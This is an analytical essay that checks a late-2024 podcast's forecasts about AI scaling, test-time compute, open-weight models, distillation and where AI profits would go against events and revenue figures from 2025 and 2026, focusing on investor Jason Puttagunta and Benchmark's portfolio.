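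Progress continued after the disappointments of late 2024, as Puttagunta expected, but the figures don't show how much of it came from test-time compute. In February 2026, Ord said in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that horizons might keep rising partly because developers were spending more on each task. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that much of this spending is ordinary, because a task that takes a person 27 times as long should take a model roughly 27 times as many tokens, just as an employer pays for more hours. Puttagunta, by contrast, meant using more compute on the same question to get a better answer. Ord expected progress to slow appreciably only from 2027, so METR's results don't refute him.

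Developers can also spend test-time compute by running many agents at once, which *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster* calls an important new direction for scaling. On 8 September 2026, for example, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). A single agent would need about a hundred years of continuous work to run for as many hours.

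A computer checked the finished proof. This kind of check accepts practically no wrong proofs, so the 34% problem from the earlier example disappears at the last step. The agents still had to judge which unfinished ideas deserved more work, which a proof checker can't do.

It is harder to say how far the agents could have got without a good idea to start from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A hint about the right method can make a nearly hopeless search feasible, so the dispute affects how much of the success to credit to the 880,000 agent-hours. Ord has since asked how the power of such swarms grows as developers add agents, which a single success can't show.

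### Whether users would wait

Puttagunta doubted that most queries would use reasoning. He said that people are impatient and that an application developer can't ask them to wait 30 minutes for a better answer. Some tasks could run in the background for a day, but he thought these were uncommon and that customers were less willing to pay for them.

Two months later, OpenAI released deep research, a research agent that took five to 30 minutes over each answer. Fortune (2025) reported that it scored nearly three times as high as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects on which those models scored about 9%. OpenAI evidently thought people would wait that long if the answer was good enough.

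Most people still weren't using reasoning, though. Sam Altman said in August 2025 that, since the release of GPT-5, the share of ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. GPT-5 could switch to reasoning automatically when a question needed it, so users no longer had to choose a separate model. Puttagunta was right about ChatGPT's users in the period these figures cover.

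Other evidence is less favourable to Puttagunta. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, reported in December 2025 that reasoning models accounted for more than half of the tokens it handled. Their share of queries was smaller, since a reasoning model uses many more tokens on each one, but the figure shows that much of the computing was going to them. Puttagunta had mostly imagined a person waiting in front of a screen, whereas somebody who gives an agent a day's work can do something else in the meantime. Whether the extra tokens are worth paying for is a separate question. In TWIML AI's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026), the Stanford professor Chris Potts discusses the possibility that token use is growing faster than the value it produces.

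### General AI in 2025

One of the podcast's guests, almost certainly Puttagunta, predicted that AI would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or come very close to it, in 2025. The speaker repeats the forecast when discussing a breakthrough in synthetic data, and the other guest then refers to what "Jason" has just said. Elsewhere, Longport's text uses "Jason" for Puttagunta, after O'Shaughnessy had asked him about the benefits of a stable model layer.

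His forecast could hardly fail because he defined AGI loosely, as a highly autonomous system that in certain cases does economically valuable tasks better than people. He said that by this standard one could easily claim AGI already existed. His example for 2025 was an agent that books a whole trip.

He was too early by stricter definitions. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was still a decade away, because models had serious cognitive deficits. At the end of that year, the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. A system that used another company's model to refine its answers repeatedly reached 54%, at $30 a puzzle.

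Less than a year later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same test, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). People still disagree about whether frontier models count as AGI. Ord wrote in *Broad Timelines* that a February 2026 article in Nature had argued that they already did. He would set the bar a bit higher, but he agreed that the question had become debatable.

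## Open models, small teams and where the money would be made

Puttagunta's argument about business began with Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. By late 2024 it included models of up to 405 billion parameters, which anyone could download for free, train further and run. In LongPort's text, he says that over the previous six weeks Benchmark had seen teams of two to five people reach the frontier this way, with several orders of magnitude less funding than a large lab. So many developers built on Llama that its design was becoming a standard, and he expected chipmakers and cloud companies to support it.

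Puttagunta thought the models would be poor assets. A rival can distil a leading model by training another model on its outputs, so a lead is hard to defend and the investment in the model quickly loses value. He expected profits to go to the applications built on them, just as most of the value went to applications in the internet and mobile booms.

That last step is the weakest. If everyone can get a good model cheaply, everyone can also build an application on one, and competition may force companies to pass the savings on to customers. An application company keeps a profit only if it has something its rivals can't copy, such as network effects, which Puttagunta did mention. Small model companies also have a problem, because a rival can distil a five-person team's model as easily as a large lab's. His answer was that such a team should sell an application with its own model inside, such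 as a programming tool built on an adapted Llama.

### What Benchmark owned

Benchmark aimed to make about 30 investments from each $500 million fund, so it had stayed out of the big labs, where a single training run could cost as much as two funds. Since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, it had made 25 AI investments, about twice its usual pace. Four were in infrastructure and the rest in applications. It had also just backed its first model company, a two-person team that Puttagunta didn't name.

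His thesis favoured Benchmark's portfolio. Cheap, interchangeable models cut costs for application companies. Benchmark had invested in Fireworks, which runs models for developers, and Cerebras, which makes AI chips, and both get more business when models use more test-time compute. These holdings are a good reason to check each step of his argument against what happened, though they don't show that he was wrong, since investors buy what they believe in.

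### What a small team can match

Suppose a team wants a model that writes database queries. It downloads Llama, trains it on several thousand requests paired with correct queries, and then compares it with the best commercial model on new requests. The adapted model may well do better. But the training taught it nothing about contract law or chemistry, and may have made it worse at them. To match the best commercial models in general, the team would have to repeat the work for every subject and ability, including ones nobody had thought to test.

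Puttagunta first said on the podcast that small teams were reaching the level of the most advanced models, especially in text. Near the end, a speaker who is probably Puttagunta said that founders were spending less than $1 million to match frontier models in specific uses, rather than broadly. This narrower claim is much easier to believe.

Deep Cogito, a start-up founded by two former Google employees, is a good test of it. Benchmark led its $13 million seed round, which closed in November 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*. Its first models, released in April 2025, were built on Llama, and the smallest beat Llama models of similar size on several benchmarks. The company later said it had trained eight models for under $3.5 million, including the cost of more than 1,000 experiments. In the company's own tests, the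 largest of these models beat DeepSeek's R1 at reasoning and came close to the best closed models.

The $3.5 million leaves out what other companies had spent on the models Deep Cogito started from. Its largest model has 671 billion parameters, the same number as R1, which suggests that it began as a DeepSeek model. So a small team can get close to the frontier cheaply if somebody else has paid for most of the development and released the model for free.

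Deep Cogito now earns money by helping businesses train custom models on their own data. Pulse 2.0's *Deep Cogito Raises $43 Million Series A* quotes an executive at Zscaler, a security company that is both a customer and an investor, saying that frontier models "were not enough for the level of specialization we needed". But cheap adaptation hasn't stopped investors from funding expensive model companies. SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026) mentions two other new companies that had raised $650 million and $1.1 billion that spring.

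O'Shaughnessy had brought up DeepSeek on the podcast as an example of a small team with little money. Three weeks later DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1. In its technical report, DeepSeek said training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek had well over a hundred people and the backing of a hedge fund. V3 is strong evidence that training a near-frontier model had become much cheaper, but it doesn't show that five people could do it.

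### How quickly a lead disappears

DeepSeek's paper on R1 also supports Puttagunta's point about distillation, because a small model learned to reason much better from a stronger model's examples than by working it out for itself. The company trained several small Llama and Qwen models (Qwen is Alibaba's open-weight family) on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by its own models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a model of the same size, that model scored 47%.

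Labs can try to make copying harder. Anthropic has publicly accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, of distilling its models. Web Directions' *Anthropic Distillation & How Models Cheat (SWE-Bench Dead)* points out that distillation is hard to tell apart from large-scale testing. It also includes a debate about whether labs might stop selling direct access to their models and offer only finished products. That would hurt the application companies as well as the copiers.

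Models were losing value fast in 2024. On the day of the podcast, Meta launched Llama 3.3 70B, which promised the performance of its 405-billion-parameter model at about a sixth the size, as IBM's *12 Days of OpenAI, NeurIPS, ARC Prize and Llama 3.3 70B* discusses. Puttagunta said the price of running models had fallen 100- or 200-fold in two years. My Podcast Data's *Latent Space* gives a 400-fold fall for OpenAI's frontier model between 2022 and 2024. Prices at the top of the market have kept falling, and Anthropic halved its price when it released Opus 5 in 2026, according to SaaStr.

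Open models have also been catching up sooner. Llama 3.1 405B, the first open equivalent of GPT-4, came out about 15 months after it. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A lag like that matters more when the frontier is moving faster. With METR's time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model three months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader can, and a model six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. If the frontier stood still, both would catch up and the leader would no longer have a better model to sell. Puttagunta's argument that models would become commodities therefore depended on his argument that pretraining had levelled off, and weakened as progress sped up.

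The supply of open models has changed too. Modest Proposal saw a risk that Meta would stop giving Llama away, and said any other company relying on it should do everything possible to keep it open. Llama then lost its lead after the poor reception of Llama 4, and Meta's newest models belong to a family called Muse. On Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, Muse Wonder scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 ("Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...", November 2026). The smaller Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task, so Meta is still pushing prices down.

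The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and American companies use them. A report by the Republican chairs of two House committees names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, in which Benchmark has invested ("US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen", The Record, November 2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Puttagunta said much the same about Llama, and companies still build on open models even though Llama, on which he based his case, has been overtaken. Using Chinese models is now politically risky, because the chairs want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

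### Whether spending would follow revenue

Modest Proposal thought a shift to test-time compute would be far better for the hyperscalers because their spending would rise and fall with revenue. To train a large model, a company spends $20 billion to $40 billion on equipment, waits most of a year and then hopes that customers will pay to use the model. With test-time compute, much of the cost arises when a customer asks a question. The hyperscalers might also need smaller data centres near their users instead of enormous training clusters, which would hurt companies that sold equipment for the clusters. He said stock-market investors hadn't begun to think about this.

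The market briefly did so on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of value, because investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. But spending kept rising. The host of Long River's *Brian Mushonga and Will Thrower* recalls that in May 2024 a forecast of $195 billion for all of big tech's capital spending in 2025 seemed shocking. Amazon alone forecast $200 billion for 2026, and estimates for the whole industry ran as high as $700 billion. According to SaaStr, Alphabet reported its first negative free cash flow, meaning its operations brought in less cash than it invested. Companies also kept using big training clusters, as the largest runs of 2026 showed.

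Modest Proposal was right about the cost of a single query, but somebody has to build the data centre first. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to a company filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, or roughly $108 billion a year if spread evenly. Its revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to cover these commitments, even if it uses most of the computing to answer customers' questions.

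Anthropic was also Modest Proposal's biggest misjudgement. He praised its engineers and its model but said it had no workable strategy, because consumers hardly knew the company and Llama would make it hard to earn much from businesses. But many customers were willing to pay for a better model even when a good one was free. Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It has since overtaken OpenAI. Growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*, and the company warns in its own filing that growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

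### Who earned the money

Professional forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", calculated that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. The exact total is uncertain. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's October figure at $50 billion, about $20 billion less than earlier reports had. Seven weeks later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, still put it at about $70 billion.

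Application companies have grown very quickly from a much smaller base. a16z's *AI Will Supercharge Modelbusters* says that Cursor went from $2 million to $300 million, where a successful software company would once have reached $6 million. Cursor's maker announced in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion. Cognition, which sells a coding agent and isn't one of Puttagunta's investments, had a run rate of $492 million according to its *More Devins in More Places* (2026). Puttagunta himself gave the figures for Legora and Manus in a 2026 interview, GTMnow's *VC*.

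| Company | Main business | Annualized revenue | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models and its own applications | $81 billion | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Models and its own applications | $50 billion | October 2026 |
| Cursor | Coding tool | over $1 billion | November 2025 |
| Cognition | Coding agent | $492 million | May 2026 |
| Legora | Software for lawyers | $100 million | March 2026 |
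| Manus | General-purpose agent | $100 million | late 2025 |

The four application companies together earn less than 2% of what the two labs earn, although the application companies' figures are older. Epoch AI cites an estimate that generative AI brings in nearly $200 billion a year, with the two labs earning about half of it. Application companies also spend some of their revenue on access to the labs' models.

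The comparison is less damaging to Puttagunta than it looks, because the labs sell applications too. ChatGPT is one, and so are the coding tools whose success, according to the independent analyst Evans (2026) in *22 March 2026*, pushed OpenAI to narrow its focus. So a good deal of the money may have gone to applications, as Puttagunta predicted, but the companies that own the models earned much of it. Evans doubted, though, that OpenAI had anything more durable than "a commodity model". Revenue also isn't profit, and the labs have far higher costs.

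Investors care most about returns, and Benchmark's were very good. In November 2025, 20VC's *Benchmark's Newest General Partner Ev Randle on Why Margins Matter Less* (2025) listed five of the firm's holdings at 20 to 60 times what it had paid, including Legora at 20 times. These were gains on paper, and Legora's valuation has since risen from $2 billion to $5.6 billion. But the labs did well for their investors too. Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion when it raised money in March 2025, and Parekh now puts its value at about $1.2 trillion. That is also about a 20-fold increase, before allowing for the new shares Anthropic has issued, and investors could put billions of dollars into Anthropic, while Legora needed only millions.

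Investing in applications has also become more expensive. The Information described Benchmark as struggling with high prices and smaller stakes in the companies it backed. In 2026 the firm raised $2 billion for its first growth fund. The hosts of GTMnow thought this would let Benchmark keep larger shares of its best companies as they raised more money. In 2024 Puttagunta had hoped that AI companies would again need little capital.

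### From a stable model layer to a changing one

On the podcast, Puttagunta called stability in the model layer a great benefit to application companies. A developer might see that a product needed several new pieces of infrastructure and a better interface but hesitate to build them, because a new model could arrive in six months that did the job unaided and made the work worthless. Modest Proposal recalled Sam Altman's warning that OpenAI would roll over companies that feared its next release. Puttagunta said that now that the labs were turning to reasoning, companies were telling him at board meetings that they were going ahead with investments they had put off for a year and a half.

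By 2025 he no longer described the model layer as stable. He told Jeevarathnam that when one open-model developer found a useful trick, the other six or seven could "catch up instantly". The best application companies planned only two to four weeks ahead because the models changed so much. They used these changes to get ahead, by finding out what each new model could do before anyone else did and turning that into a feature for their customers.

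He had also become less confident that applications would keep the profits in coding, which he considered the best use of AI. The large labs were all releasing coding products, and the fierce competition gave developers "magical tools at unbelievable prices". He compared it to the food-delivery wars in San Francisco around 2012, when companies would take a burrito across the city without charging for delivery. He thought companies in other fields were safer, because they stored their customers' data and became part of their daily work.

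In 2026 Puttagunta told GTMnow that Legora had succeeded by betting that foundation models would get much better. In early 2024 most of its competitors were building custom models and elaborate frameworks to make up for the models' limitations. Legora's founders left that problem to the labs and spent their time learning how lawyers work, with an office inside a law firm. Benchmark invested in March 2024. When Puttagunta welcomed a pause in model progress nine months later, he had already backed a company that was counting on continued progress.

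These positions can be reconciled. A better model destroys the value of software that compensates for a weak one, but it adds value to software that supplies what the model lacks, such as a client's documents or knowledge of how a firm works. Puttagunta's 2024 argument was mostly about how stable models protect companies that make the first kind of software, and his later examples are mostly companies that gained from better models.

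Better models have created another problem for applications. Puttagunta said in 2026 that the cost of writing another line of code was approaching zero and that customers could build simple applications themselves with Claude or Codex. In his view, a start-up now had to offer expertise and service that customers couldn't easily reproduce. He still saw a place for custom models, especially for images and video, but warned that his view might change within six months.

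His view of computing power changed most clearly. In 2024 he said small companies were no longer badly short of GPUs, and described a bank's technology chief who had bought so many in advance that running AI applications on them was practically free. Asked in 2026 what company he wished someone would build, he pointed to the limit on how many data centres the United States can build and said he was excited by anything that added capacity. His most recent investment, Starcloud, was based on that idea.
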